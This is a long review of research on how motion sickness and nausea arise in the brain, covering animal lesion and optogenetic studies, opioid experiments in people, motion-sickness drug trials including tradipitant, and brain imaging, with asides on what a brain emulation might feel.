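One experiment on rats suggests that the vagus may play some part in motion sickness after all. Fox and McKenna (1988), in *Conditioned Taste Aversion Induced by Motion Is Prevented by Selective Vagotomy*, cut the branches of the vagus that serve the stomach. On three separate days, they then gave the rats vinegar-flavoured water and spun them for half an hour at 25 turns a minute. Intact rats and rats that had similar surgery without having the nerve cut drank less of the vinegar water each time. The nine rats whose vagus branches had been cut kept drinking as much as before.

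Motion disturbs the stomach's rhythm in people, so the intact rats may have learned to avoid vinegar partly because of signals from a disturbed stomach. But the surgery also cut the fibres that carry commands from the brain to the stomach, so Fox and McKenna could not tell whether the rats had lost a sensation or a bodily response. If feedback from the stomach contributes to motion sickness, an emulation without a simulated stomach might feel less nausea, though the evidence on vomiting suggests that the main motion route would still work.

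### Removing the area postrema

In 1954 Wang and Chinn concluded from experiments on dogs that motion sickness depends on the area postrema. In 1980 Brizzee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about squirrel monkeys. These findings left open the possibility that motion makes animals sick by releasing a chemical into the blood, which the area postrema then detects.

Two experiments in 1986 contradicted this view. In one, reported in *Motion sickness reflex arc bypasses the area postrema in cats*, Borison and Borison (1986) removed the area postrema from ten cats and later bounced them on a platform hung from springs. All five cats not previously tested for motion sickness became sick, as did four of the five already known to be susceptible. As a group, the operated cats got sick more easily than normal ones.

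Wilpizeski, Lowry and Goldman (1986), in *Motion-induced sickness following bilateral ablation of area postrema in squirrel monkeys*, spun their animals at 30 turns a minute for two hours a day over ten days. Some monkeys had lost the area postrema, and others had undergone a sham operation that left it in place. Every monkey in both groups vomited on at least two days, although losing the area postrema altered the pattern of vomiting.

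Fox and colleagues tested the same animals with drugs as well as motion, to address the possibility that the surgeons had left some of the area postrema behind. After the operation, cats no longer vomited when injected with xylazine, a sedative that normally makes them do so, and did not learn to avoid a drink paired with it. Monkeys no longer learned to avoid a drink paired with lithium chloride. When exposed to motion, however, both species learned to avoid a drink paired with it, and some animals vomited. Three of the seven operated monkeys never vomited during these sessions, compared with one of five intact monkeys. These groups are too small to show whether the surgery weakened the vomiting response somewhat, but it clearly did not abolish it.

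Experiments on rats had the same result. In *Role of the Area Postrema in Three Putative Measures of Motion Sickness*, Sutton, Fox and Daunton (1988) operated on 57 rats to remove the area postrema, and used only the results from the 38 in which a microscope showed it was completely gone. These rats did not learn to avoid sugar water paired with lithium chloride. But after being spun on a tilted platform, they learned to avoid vinegar just as well as normal rats did, and took longer to start drinking it again. Removing the area postrema had no effect on two other proposed signs of motion sickness, drinking less after the ride and producing more droppings during it.

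The surgeons in the 1954 study may have damaged more than they intended. Borison and Borison found that only one of their cats lost its susceptibility to motion sickness, and they attributed this to excessive damage around the area postrema, which lies right beside the nucleus of the solitary tract. The later results mean that leaving the area postrema out of an emulation would probably prevent sickness from simulated poisons but not motion sickness.

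### What the cells of the area postrema detect

Researchers can now study each type of cell in the area postrema separately. They identify a type by a gene it uses and insert new genes into only those cells. One method, optogenetics, makes the cells respond to light from an implanted fibre. Another, chemogenetics, makes them respond to a drug that otherwise has little effect. Researchers can also kill the chosen cells or make them glow when they are active.

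Many of the cells that trigger nausea carry the GLP-1 receptor (GLP1R), the target of weight-loss drugs such as semaglutide. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which activating these cells made mice avoid a flavour. Killing the cells eliminated the avoidance that normally follows exposure to lithium chloride, exendin-4 (a drug that activates the receptor) or a bacterial toxin.

The area postrema also contains cells that suppress nausea. Zhang, Vincelette and colleagues (2022), in *A brainstem circuit for nausea suppression*, activated its inhibitory cells and found that lithium chloride no longer made mice avoid a flavour. The gut hormone GIP had the same effect. In brain slices, GIP reduced the activity of 8 of 13 cells that carry GFRAL, a receptor for a hormone that the body releases when its cells are stressed. Some of the inhibitory cells also carry mu-opioid receptors, so opioids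 might affect nausea here too.

Zhang and colleagues found that the inhibitory cells also connect to some cells in the nucleus of the solitary tract. Removing the whole area postrema would end that inhibition, which might help explain why Borison and Borison's cats became more prone to motion sickness. This is a guess, since the 2022 experiments did not involve motion.

Recordings from live animals suggest that the label "nausea cell" is too simple. *Functional segregation of body-brain signals in the area postrema* (López-Cruz, Figueredo Burgos and colleagues, 2026) reports the first recordings from the area postrema in behaving animals. The GFRAL cells responded, as expected, to lithium chloride, the chemotherapy drug cisplatin and a fungal toxin, but they responded about as strongly when hungry mice drank a fat emulsion. The mice showed no distress and kept drinking just as much of it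 over four sessions, so they had apparently not learned to associate it with feeling ill.

The GLP1R cells are also involved in appetite. Yacawych, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A single dorsal vagal complex circuit mediates the aversive and anorectic responses*, bred mice with almost no GLP-1 receptors in the brain except in the area postrema. When given the weight-loss drug liraglutide, these mice lost weight and learned to avoid a flavour. Activity in one of these cell types is therefore not enough to show that an animal feels sick, and for the same reason, firing GFRAL cells would not be enough to show that an emulated mouse felt nausea.

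### Switching on the vestibular nuclei

If motion sickness begins in the vestibular nuclei, activating the right cells there should make an animal sick without moving it. Machuca-Márquez and colleagues tested this in mice. To measure the effects of motion, they first spun mice for four one-minute periods at four times the force of gravity. The mice then moved less, ate less and became up to 4°C colder than mice that had not been spun. They also learned to avoid sugar water that the researchers had paired with the spinning.

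Silencing the excitatory cells of the vestibular nuclei during the spin prevented most of these effects, although the mice still cooled a little. The researchers then used light to activate these cells in mice that had not been spun, and did the same with a smaller group of cells that make cholecystokinin (CCK), better known as a gut hormone. Finally, they shone light on the parabrachial nucleus to activate only the fibres that reach it from the CCK cells. The table shows the results.

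| Treatment | Moved less | Ate less | Got colder | Avoided the flavour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning | Yes | Yes | Up to 4°C | Yes |
| Light on excitatory vestibular cells | Yes | Yes | Up to 3°C | No |
| Light on CCK vestibular cells | Yes | Yes | About 4.5°C | Yes |
| Light on CCK fibres in the parabrachial nucleus | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Activating the CCK cells reproduced all four effects of spinning. Activating only their fibres in the parabrachial nucleus reproduced two of the effects, but not the loss of appetite or the reduced movement, so separate pathways probably cause those. An emulation that included only some of these pathways might cool its simulated body without losing its appetite, or the reverse.

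The second row is harder to interpret. Mice whose excitatory cells had been activated refused ordinary food and water for half an hour but drank a chocolate-flavoured liquid diet normally, so they could evidently swallow. A badly nauseated animal would probably refuse the chocolate too, and these mice did not learn to avoid the sugar water either. They may have felt dizzy or unmotivated without feeling sick. The researchers suggest that the larger group includes cells with opposing effects.

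The light flashed 40 times a second, matching the fastest rates at which these cells fire when mice move about. Ordinary movement does not make mice sick, so a high firing rate alone cannot be enough to cause sickness. But the light activated many cells at once and on only one side of the brain. That resembles the lopsided signal people get when one inner ear suddenly fails, which causes vertigo. Machuca-Márquez and colleagues accept that the light may have caused the other signs indirectly, by upsetting the animals' balance.

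They also could not show that the CCK cells are necessary for motion sickness. When they silenced these cells, the mice moved less even before the spin and could not move at all after it. They instead injected devazepide, a drug that blocks one of the CCK receptors. Mice given the drug moved normally after the spin and did not avoid the sugar water. But the drug reached the whole body, and CCK also acts in the gut, so the experiment does not prove that the drug worked by blocking signals from the vestibular nuclei.

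*Vestibular Neurons Link Motion Sickness, Behavioural Thermoregulation and Metabolic Balance in Mice* (Tu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) traced the fall in temperature along a similar route. Motion activated excitatory cells in one part of the medial vestibular nucleus. Activating these cells with light cooled the mice through signals to the parabrachial nucleus, and inhibiting that connection prevented motion from cooling them. Inhibiting the cells for a long period also stopped mice from becoming obese on a fattening diet, even though they ate as much as before. The pathway therefore seems to influence metabolism in general, so the cooling may be a poor guide to how sick a mouse feels.

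### Predicted and unexpected motion

These experiments show what happens when vestibular cells fire, but not how the brain detects that a movement was unexpected. The best candidates for cells that signal unexpected motion are the ones Oman and Cullen describe in monkeys, which respond less when the animal turns its own head. Machuca-Márquez and colleagues identified the CCK cells by gene and did not compare active with passive movement, so we don't know whether these cells belong to the same group.

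Maruta gives a reason to doubt that nausea simply increases with the total activity of the monkey cells. These cells fire more when a turning animal can also see its surroundings go by, because the visual and vestibular signals agree. On Earth, however, seeing stationary surroundings protects people from motion sickness. If the cells contribute to nausea, other parts of the brain must presumably distinguish firing that signals a conflict from firing that only signals a turn.

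Experiments on monkeys also suggest that the brain needs to combine two kinds of vestibular signal to produce motion sickness. Squirrel monkeys that moved freely in a rotating cage no longer got sick after surgeons destroyed their otolith organs. Squirrel monkeys also became immune after toxic drugs damaged their semicircular canals but spared their otoliths. We would expect both results if the brain needs both signals to detect a conflict.

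The comparison may take place partly in the nodulus and uvula, two small regions of the cerebellum. *The otolith vermis* describes them as the brain's internal model of head motion. Recordings show that their main output cells help separate gravity from acceleration in the otoliths' signal, which is close to the calculation at the centre of the subjective vertical theory of motion sickness. Damaging the two regions should therefore change how easily an animal gets sick.

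In early experiments, animals with damage to the nodulus and uvula became immune to sickness on a swing. But a later study found that such damage did not change how much clay the animals ate, a measure of nausea, after exposure to strong artificial gravity. Other studies found that the damage could itself cause vomiting soon after surgery. Maruta suggests that the immediate and long-term effects may differ, and that parallel circuits through the cerebellum may have opposite effects on the body. A brain that has just lost its internal model might make large errors at first, and later stop comparing its predictions with what it senses.

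The early results also conflict with a simple explanation based on velocity storage. In Dai and colleagues' tests, people whose estimate of a rotation faded faster tolerated more head movements. Damage to the nodulus and uvula makes the estimate last longer, so it should have made the animals more prone to sickness. But the damage also stops the brain from adjusting the estimate to the direction of gravity, and that loss may matter more than how long the estimate lasts.

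Wan and colleagues used warning sounds to test the effect of prediction without removing any part of the brain. They spun male mice for 40 seconds on each of ten days. One group heard three seconds of quiet noise just before the spin started and again just before it stopped. Another heard the same noise at random times during the spin, and a third heard only the room's background noise. The sounds made no clear difference during the first five days. From the sixth day, mice that heard the noise at predictable times circled less after the spin than the other two groups, and on the tenth day they also ate more. Their advantage disappeared on the eleventh day, when the researchers stopped playing the noise to them.

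The random-noise control shows that the benefit came from the timing of the sound and not merely from hearing it. Conflict theory predicts this, since the mice had time to learn what the warning meant. But the main measure was how much a mouse circled in the first ten seconds after a spin, which is probably closer to dizziness than to nausea.

Wan and colleagues traced the effect to excitatory vestibular cells that make the protein cerebellin-2. Very few of these cells also make CCK. Activating the cerebellin-2 cells made mice circle, and killing them reduced circling and improved appetite after repeated spins. Their connections to the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region, promote the movement signs, while those to the nucleus of the solitary tract contribute to avoidance. The warning sound reduces the cells' activity through an inhibitory pathway from the central amygdala, a region involved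 in fear and learning. An emulation of the brainstem alone would lack this pathway and might get no benefit from a warning.

Jiang and colleagues studied connections from the claustrum, a thin sheet of cells beneath the cortex, to the postrhinal cortex, which helps with navigation. Rotation reduced activity in both regions. Activating the excitatory connections between them made spun mice move more and helped them find the place in a water tank where a platform had been, but did not improve their abnormal gait. Reduced activity in this pathway may be one way motion sickness causes disorientation, but it does not seem to be enough to cause sickness, because suppressing the same connections had no detectable effect on healthy mice. The researchers tested these connections only in males, because the same rotation had little effect on females' movement or navigation.

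### Where pain and nausea meet

The parabrachial nucleus receives signals about nausea from the area postrema and the nucleus of the solitary tract, and about motion from the vestibular nuclei. According to *Pain Perception and Modulation*, it also receives pain signals from the spinal cord and passes them to the central amygdala and, through a relay, to the insula, a region of cortex that deals with bodily feelings. Silencing parabrachial cells that connect to the amygdala reduces the extra pain that follows an injury without changing normal responses to harmful stimuli. This suggests that these cells contribute more to pain's unpleasantness or intensity than to detecting damage.

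Many of the studies focus on parabrachial cells that make calcitonin gene-related peptide (CGRP). Some researchers regard these cells as a general alarm. *Calcitonin gene related peptide α is dispensable for many danger-related motivational responses* lists electric shocks, pinches, heat, lithium chloride and bacterial toxins among the things that activate them. In *Sex differences in the role of parabrachial in nociception and pain*, Smith, Ji and colleagues (2023) recorded the cells' responses to painful stimuli in awake male mice. Machuca-Márquez and colleagues found that spinning activates about a quarter of the cells, and that devazepide halves this proportion.

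These results show that pain and nausea both activate CGRP cells, but not that the same individual cells make both unpleasant. If a pinch activated half of the CGRP cells and spinning activated the other half, researchers who measured all the cells together would still see a response to both.

Jarvie, Ravi and colleagues (2025), in *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety*, showed why this matters by watching individual CGRP cells through a tiny lens in the brains of live mice. When hungry mice drank a liquid food, 23 percent of the cells responded. Lithium chloride activated 43 percent. If the two responses were unrelated, about 10 percent of the cells should respond to both:

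0.23 × 0.43 ≈ 0.10

Only 4 percent did. Another 4 percent responded to both the food and a fungal toxin that causes nausea. Eating and sickness therefore seem to activate largely separate groups within a population that researchers had often treated as one.

Jarvie and colleagues did not test pain in these recordings, but they traced the inputs to the CGRP cells using a virus that spreads backwards through connected cells. The virus reached both the area postrema and a part of the brainstem that receives pain and temperature signals from the face. However, it started from many CGRP cells at once, so the tracing does not show that any single cell receives both kinds of input.

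Recordings of single cells have also shown that different parabrachial cells respond to different stimuli on the skin. *Brainstem enkephalinergic neural circuit underlying cold-induced pain relief in mice* reports that one group responded to both hot water and a hard pinch on the tail, while another responded to cold water. The cells that responded to heat and pinching became less active in the cold. Some parabrachial cells therefore respond to more than one kind of painful stimulus, but this experiment did not test their response to nauseating ones.

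Researchers still lack a recording of the same CGRP cells during both pain and motion sickness. Spinning a mouse with a microscope on its head would be difficult, but they could pinch its tail and then use light to activate the fibres from its vestibular nuclei. If the same cells responded to both, silencing them in an emulation might relieve pain and nausea together. Silencing only the pain cells would leave the nausea untouched if different cells responded. Either way, blocking pain signals in the spinal cord would not stop motion signals, which reach the parabrachial nucleus by a separate route.

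Pain and nausea could still converge later, even if they activate different parabrachial cells. *Beyond symptom*, a 2026 article on vomiting and pain in migraine, proposes that connections from the parabrachial nucleus to the amygdala carry both. It cites an experiment on rats in which antibodies against the peptide CGRP counteracted nausea that depended on CGRP release in the amygdala. But the researchers gave the antibodies outside the brain, and they enter the brain poorly, so they may have acted elsewhere. CGRP cells also release glutamate, a fast-acting transmitter that these antibodies do not block. Removing CGRP is therefore a weaker intervention than silencing the cells, and mice can still produce many of their responses to danger without CGRP.

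## Whether blocking pain relieves nausea: drug studies, patients and brain scans

In hospitals, strong painkillers often cause nausea. We might have expected them to relieve it, because signals for pain and nausea both reach the parabrachial nucleus. *Opioid-Induced Nausea Involves a Vestibular Problem Preventable by Head-Rest* (Lehnen, Heuser and colleagues, 2015) cites estimates that about a third of patients on opioids such as morphine suffer nausea and vomiting. Some surgical patients would accept pain to avoid it. But most patients on opioids have also had an operation, an anaesthetic or a serious illness, so it is hard to know how much of their nausea comes from the painkiller. Lehnen and colleagues therefore gave an opioid to healthy men.

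### An opioid that makes head movements sickening

The drug was remifentanil, a short-acting opioid that anaesthetists use during surgery. Thirty-six men received it through a vein at 0.15 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. They lay still and half upright for 30 minutes at this dose. A researcher then moved them once a second, through about 45 degrees each way, and the drip ran for another 15 minutes. Before the study, the same kinds of movement without the drug had not made any of the men feel sick.

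| Men | What the researcher moved | Nauseated while still | Nauseated after movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Head and trunk, 5 times | 0 | 7 |
| 10 | Head and trunk, 5 times | 1 | 7 |
| 16 | Head only, 20 times about each of three axes | 3 | 9 |
| All 36 | | 4 (11%) | 23 (64%) |

Three of the first ten men vomited. Each had only one session, so the drug might simply have needed more than half an hour to make them sick. To check this, the researchers tested the other 26 men twice, keeping them still the whole time on one day and moving them on another. In the second group of ten, only one man felt any nausea after lying still for 45 minutes, and he rated it 1 out of 10. On the day they were moved, seven rated their nausea between 4 and 10, where 10 meant vomiting.

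The drug also weakened the reflex that turns the eyes against the head. The canals drive this reflex, and researchers measure its strength as

gain = eye speed / head speed

A perfect reflex has a gain of 1. In the 20 men of the first two groups, the average gain was 0.92 before the drip, 0.60 during it and 0.91 afterwards. If a man's head turned at 100 degrees per second, his eyes would normally turn back at 92, so the scene would slip across his retina at 8 degrees per second. On the drug, his eyes would turn back at 60, so the scene would slip at 40. After the drip stopped, half of the lost gain returned in about five minutes, roughly as fast as the body clears the drug.

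Lehnen and colleagues conclude that the opioid causes a form of motion sickness. In their account, the drug reduces the canals' response to a nod, so the brain receives a weaker signal than it has learned to expect, and the difference is a sensory conflict. When the head is still, there is hardly any signal to weaken, which would explain why most of the men felt well until someone moved them.

The size of the drop in gain did not predict who felt sick, which weakens this argument. Among the ten men in the second group, the correlation was slightly negative (r = −0.20, p = 0.58). The reflex weakened in every man tested, but about a third never felt nauseated. Conflict theory allows for this because people differ widely in susceptibility. Ten men are also too few to rule out a moderate correlation. But the opioid may also have acted directly on the brainstem's vomiting circuits, making the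 men react to movements they would normally tolerate. The experiments can't separate these explanations. They also had no placebo drip, so men who knew that opioids cause nausea may have expected to feel sick.

It is also unclear where the drug acted. Opioid receptors are present in the inner ear of rats, in the vestibular nuclei and in the cerebellum. All the men developed downbeat nystagmus, a flickering of the eyes that suggests the cerebellum was affected. Remifentanil may therefore have disturbed the brain's calculations about head movement as well as the signal from the canals.

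Two years later the same group tested whether the conflict involved vision. In *Preventing opioid-induced nausea and vomiting*, Heuser, Schulz and colleagues gave 14 men the same dose on two days, once with their eyes open and once with eye patches. After 30 minutes a researcher bent each man forward and back ten times. The median nausea rating rose from zero to 2.5 with the eyes open and from zero to 1.5 with the patches, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25). Nine men felt nauseated with their eyes open and eight with the patches. The study was too small to rule out that vision made the nausea somewhat worse, but vision clearly was not necessary for it.

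Heuser and colleagues think the most likely conflict is between the canals and the otoliths. Suppose that the drug weakens the signals for forward bending as much as it weakened the eye reflex, which the researchers measured only for turns to the left and right. When the head tips forward by 45 degrees, the canals' contribution would then correspond to

45 × 0.60 / 0.92 ≈ 29 degrees

If the drug spares the otoliths, they would register the full 45 degrees. The brain would then have a 16-degree disagreement about which way is up, the kind of error that causes nausea according to the subjective vertical theory. A conflict with the sense of neck position is also possible.

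If the drug's effect on balance causes the nausea, waiting for the drug to wear off should prevent it. An experiment tested this in 16 young women at high risk of nausea after surgery. Each received remifentanil for 30 minutes with her head taped still. A researcher then bent her forward, backward and sideways, starting 5 minutes after the drip stopped on one day and either 35 or 60 minutes after it stopped on another, depending on her group. In the 35-minute group, median nausea was 5.0 after the 5-minute wait and 2.0 after the longer wait (p = 0.094). In the 60-minute group, it was 3.5 after the 5-minute wait and 0.5 after the longer wait (p = 0.031).

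These results fit the explanation only roughly. If the women's reflexes recovered as fast as the men's, about half of the weakening would have remained after 5 minutes, but only about 1 percent after 35. Yet many of the women who waited 35 minutes still felt some nausea. The movements alone may have caused mild nausea, which the researchers could not rule out because they did not test the women without the drug. The opioid might also have had a direct effect on nausea that outlasted its effect on the eye reflex.

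Opioids can make pain more bearable as well as weaker, but the drug did not take away the unpleasantness of nausea in the second group. All seven men in that group who became nauseated after the movements called nausea the drug's worst effect, ahead of itching, slow breathing and difficulty swallowing. If opioids acted on a stage that makes both pain and nausea unpleasant, the men might have noticed their nausea without minding it much. The drug might still have reduced the unpleasantness, but nobody could compare the same nausea with and without it.

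### Opioids that prevent vomiting in animals

Animal experiments seem to contradict these findings. In *Effects of naloxone on motion sickness in cats* (Lucot, 2016), small doses of naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, made cats more sensitive to motion. They vomited more often, and each bout of retching and vomiting lasted longer. The opioid fentanyl shortened the bouts. The simplest interpretation is that a cat's own opioids restrain vomiting, and that fentanyl adds to this effect while naloxone blocks it.

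*Opioid receptor involvement in the adaptation to motion sickness in Suncus murinus* (Javid, 2001) tested morphine and naloxone in Asian house shrews shaken from side to side once a second. Morphine reduced their vomiting, more so at the larger of two doses, and naloxone cancelled this protection. Unlike in cats, naloxone alone had no effect when the shrews were exposed to the motion only once.

Morphine at one milligram per kilogram made shrews vomit if they had received naloxone first. Morphine therefore seems to have two opposing actions in these animals, one that triggers vomiting and another that prevents it. The preventive action is normally stronger, but naloxone apparently blocked it more completely than the triggering action, so the shrews vomited.

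In dogs too, opioids can either cause or prevent vomiting, depending on the dose. Sedative doses of morphine, fentanyl and methadone prevented awake dogs from vomiting when given copper sulphate, which irritates the gut, or apomorphine, which acts on the area postrema. Of the three, only morphine also caused vomiting, at doses too low to prevent it. Sleepiness doesn't explain the protection, because sedatives such as diazepam did not stop apomorphine from causing vomiting. The experiments did not involve motion.

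Whether an opioid causes or prevents vomiting probably depends on where it acts and how much of it gets there. A small dose can easily reach the area postrema, where some of the cells that suppress nausea carry opioid receptors. Opioids generally quiet the cells they act on, so morphine may cause nausea by quieting these. A larger dose could also quiet the circuits deeper in the brainstem that produce vomiting. Remifentanil's effect on balance would be a third action, which matters only when the head moves. The shrews and cats were moving, but opioids still reduced their vomiting, so in those species the suppression must have outweighed any extra sensory conflict.

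Preventing vomiting also does not necessarily prevent nausea. Lucot scored the cats' other signs of sickness, and none of the drugs changed the score, but he considered the scale of little value. A cat on fentanyl may have felt just as ill even though it retched for less time.

Javid also tested adaptation by shaking shrews every two days for 11 sessions. Animals that received salt water or a low dose of naloxone vomited less as the sessions went on. Those that received a high dose of naloxone before the second and later sessions did not improve significantly. The body's own opioids may therefore help animals get used to motion. If they do the same in people, an emulation without working opioid receptors might adapt more slowly, even if its neural connections could change.

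Opioids are a poor test of whether pain relief itself affects nausea, because they also act directly on the nausea and balance systems. An ordinary painkiller such as ibuprofen, which reduces the production of chemicals that sensitise damage-sensing nerves, would be a better test. Ibuprofen is not a standard treatment for motion sickness, and none of the trials described here compared it, or any other non-opioid painkiller, with a placebo during nauseating motion. Such a trial would also need to measure nausea separately, because a painkiller could lower a total sickness score by relieving headaches alone.

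### Drugs that do help with motion sickness

The established drugs for motion sickness are not painkillers. Scopolamine, usually worn as a skin patch, blocks one type of receptor for the transmitter acetylcholine. Older antihistamines such as dimenhydrinate and meclizine block histamine receptors. *The Neurophysiology and Treatment of Motion Sickness* (Koch, Cascorbi and colleagues, 2018) attributes their benefit to effects on the vestibular system and the brainstem's vomiting circuits. Neither type of drug prevents motion sickness completely, and both can impair alertness.

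*Tradipitant (NEREUS) to Prevent Vomiting From Motion Sickness in Adults*, a September 2026 article in the independent drug-review newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, cites an analysis of small trials in which scopolamine patches roughly halved the number of people who became motion sick. The article describes the antihistamines as about equally effective. Koch and colleagues are more cautious, writing that no prospective randomised studies have tested the patch for motion sickness and that placebos alone can have considerable effects.

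Drugs for other kinds of nausea often work less well against motion sickness. Ondansetron is a standard treatment for nausea after chemotherapy and surgery, but doctors generally consider it ineffective for motion sickness. It blocks the 5-HT3 receptor, through which serotonin excites the vagus nerve, and motion signals can cause nausea without that step. Koch and colleagues also advise against metoclopramide, which blocks dopamine receptors, for motion sickness.

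Ginger is a possible exception. Koch and colleagues mention a placebo-controlled study in which it seemed to help sea cadets, and researchers believe that it also blocks 5-HT3 receptors. But if ginger helped the cadets by blocking those receptors, ondansetron should help with seasickness too. Ginger may act in some other way, or its benefit may be smaller than the study suggested.

The newest drug, tradipitant, gives the clearest evidence that vomiting and nausea can occur separately. It blocks the neurokinin-1 (NK-1) receptor, where the transmitter substance P acts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it on 30 December 2025, and *Small-Molecule Drugs Approved by the FDA in 2025* describes it as the first new drug treatment for motion sickness since the scopolamine patch of 1979.

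The FDA based its decision mainly on two trials in which adults with a history of motion sickness took one dose of tradipitant or a placebo about an hour before a boat trip. Every 30 minutes they recorded whether they had vomited and rated their nausea from 0 (none) to 4 (very severe). The table gives the results from the drug's label, *NEREUS (tradipitant) capsules, for oral use* (FDA, 2025).

| Trial | Treatment | People | Vomited | Average worst nausea |
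|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Placebo | 122 | 44% | 2.4 |
| First | 85 mg | 123 | 20% | 2.4 |
| First | 170 mg | 120 | 18% | 2.3 |
| Second | Placebo | 106 | 38% | 2.4 |
| Second | 85 mg | 104 | 18% | 2.5 |
| Second | 170 mg | 106 | 10% | 2.2 |

The drug at least halved the number of people who vomited but did not significantly change how nauseated participants felt. Polymeropoulos, Kiely and colleagues (2025), in *Motion Syros*, describe the first trial in more detail. After adjusting for port and wave height, they estimate that the larger dose changed the worst nausea rating by between −0.40 and +0.24 points. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, though a small one is still possible.

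The researchers, who all worked for the drug's manufacturer, Vanda Pharmaceuticals, suggest that vomiting may have relieved nausea for a while. People on the placebo vomited more, so this relief could have made their ratings misleadingly low. The explanation would be stronger if the trial had compared average nausea over the trip, but it compared each person's worst rating, which for many people probably came just before they vomited.

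After the trial, Polymeropoulos and colleagues also counted the people who had both severe nausea and vomiting, and found 38 percent on the placebo and 18 percent on tradipitant. But most people who vomited also had severe nausea (46 of 54 on the placebo and 44 of 46 on the drug), so a drug that only prevented vomiting would have produced nearly the same result.

An earlier trial may show some relief from nausea, though it rated nausea and vomiting on a single scale. *Tradipitant in the Treatment of Motion Sickness* (Polymeropoulos, Czeisler and colleagues, 2020) reports that among 126 people taken to sea, 17.5 percent of those on tradipitant vomited, compared with 39.7 percent of those on placebo. The scale ran from no symptoms (0) through severe nausea (4) and retching (5) to vomiting (6). Across all the trips, average worst scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. Among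 the 37 people who met rough seas, however, the average was significantly lower on tradipitant (3.19) than on placebo (4.57).

Much of that difference could come from the vomiting alone. In rough seas, 15.8 percent of the drug group vomited and 72.2 percent of the placebo group did. Suppose that tradipitant had no effect on nausea and merely turned people who would have vomited (6) into people with severe nausea (4). The average would still fall by

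(0.722 − 0.158) × (6 − 4) ≈ 1.1 points

That leaves only about 0.3 points to explain, which is well within chance for so small a group.

Tradipitant is approved to prevent vomiting caused by motion in adults, but not to prevent nausea. Worst Pills, Best Pills advises readers to wait seven years before using it, and notes that nobody has compared it with the older drugs. *Tradipitant Cuts Semaglutide-Induced Vomiting in Phase 3 Trial* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the drug reduced vomiting by 27 percent, compared with a placebo, after a single dose of the weight-loss drug semaglutide. Vanda plans to ask the FDA to approve this use too.

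Semaglutide acts on cells in the area postrema, a structure that motion sickness does not require. A drug that reduces vomiting from both semaglutide and motion may therefore act where the two routes have joined, such as the nucleus of the solitary tract, which has many NK-1 receptors. The drug's label describes its exact mechanism as not fully established, and the gut also has NK-1 receptors. But if the drug does act where the routes join, motion signals could still travel from the vestibular nuclei to the forebrain by another path and cause nausea. Similarly, an engineer who silenced only an emulation's vomiting circuits might stop it retching but leave it feeling ill.

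### People who feel little pain

A few people are born with damage-sensing nerves that barely work or don't work at all. If nausea depended on those nerves, these people should rarely feel it.

Familial dysautonomia, an inherited disorder, suggests that blocking pain does not relieve nausea. Cascella, Muzio and colleagues (2022), in *Pathophysiology of Nociception and Rare Genetic Disorders with Increased Pain Threshold*, describe patients who feel little or no pain but have repeated crises of vomiting. Goldstein (2024), in *Linking the Extended Autonomic System with the Homeostat Theory*, adds that nausea, a racing heart, sweating and high blood pressure accompany these crises.

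Weak pain signals are evidently not enough to prevent nausea. Their effect on its strength is much harder to determine, because the disorder also disrupts the autonomic nerves, which control the heart, blood vessels and gut. Goldstein reports that dopamine in the blood is high during the vomiting, and that carbidopa, a drug that reduces the body's production of dopamine and related chemicals, makes the vomiting milder. Apomorphine, which made the dogs vomit, imitates dopamine. The crises may therefore be nausea with a chemical cause that would be just as bad in someone who feels pain normally. Motion also doesn't trigger the crises, so we can't tell from them whether patients are unusually sensitive or resistant to motion sickness.

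People with congenital insensitivity to pain would provide a better test, because their condition is about the closest natural equivalent to removing only the pain input from a virtual body. They feel no pain from birth, even from burns and broken bones. According to GeneReviews' *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview*, all causes of the condition either stop nociceptors from working or prevent them from developing, while touch, vibration and position sense are typically normal.

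There is little evidence so far on whether these patients feel nausea. The characteristic clinical findings in GeneReviews include injuries, infections and problems with body temperature, but neither nausea nor immunity to it. Doctors look for whatever endangers these patients, so the omission is weak evidence either way. GeneReviews does list vomiting in one affected family, whose condition is caused by a change in the gene *ZFHX2*. But members of this family can still feel headaches, lower back pain and the pain of childbirth, so their vomiting does not show what happens when pain is entirely absent.

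Researchers could study this by asking people with the condition about past travel sickness and then testing volunteers in a rotating chair, with unaffected relatives for comparison. Recruitment would be difficult, since GeneReviews estimates that about one person in a million has the condition and reports fewer than 30 cases in the United Kingdom. But a small group might be enough to detect complete protection. In Kennedy's storm study, ten men without working inner ears were enough to show a strong resistance to seasickness. Volunteers would need careful selection, because some forms of the condition also affect sweating, the gut or intellectual development. One common form also removes the sense of smell, which could matter on a ship that smells of diesel but not in a clean laboratory.

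### Nausea in the brain scanner

The evidence from drug studies and patients mainly concerns pain signals and opioid receptors. It provides little information about whether the same forebrain mechanisms make pain and nausea unpleasant. To look for those mechanisms, researchers have scanned people's brains while making them nauseated.

Koch and colleagues summarise experiments of this kind, including one that Napadow and colleagues published in 2013. Volunteers lay in a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner and watched moving stripes that made them feel they were moving. About half became nauseated. The scanner tracked changes in blood oxygen, which follow brain cell activity by a few seconds.

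As nausea began, activity rose in the amygdala, the putamen (a region involved in movement and learning) and the dorsal pons, the part of the brainstem that contains the parabrachial nucleus. Once nausea had become stronger and more persistent, activity was also high in the insula, the cingulate cortex, and the prefrontal and premotor cortex. The early activity is a better candidate for a cause of nausea, since the later activity could be a response to already feeling ill, but the early activity might also reflect alarm or a change in breathing.

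Like nausea, pain activates the insula and the cingulate cortex, but this doesn't show that these regions make both sensations unpleasant. They also respond to many other things that demand attention or disturb the body, some of which are not unpleasant. A person who feels sick in a scanner is probably worrying about vomiting, suppressing an urge to move and deciding how to rate the feeling, and someone with a hot probe on her arm is doing much the same. Any of these could cause the shared activity.

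The scans are also too coarse to show whether the same cells respond to both pain and nausea. A typical scan divides the brain into cubes about three millimetres wide, and each cube of cortex contains several hundred thousand nerve cells. A cube could therefore show activity during both pain and nausea even if different cells responded to each. In Jarvie's mice, mostly separate cells responded to food and to lithium chloride.

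A more detailed analysis of the pattern across many cubes could show whether a computer can tell pain from nausea in the same person. If it can, the two differ somewhere in the brain, although they might still share the part that makes them unpleasant. The scanner might only be too coarse to detect a difference if the computer can't tell them apart.

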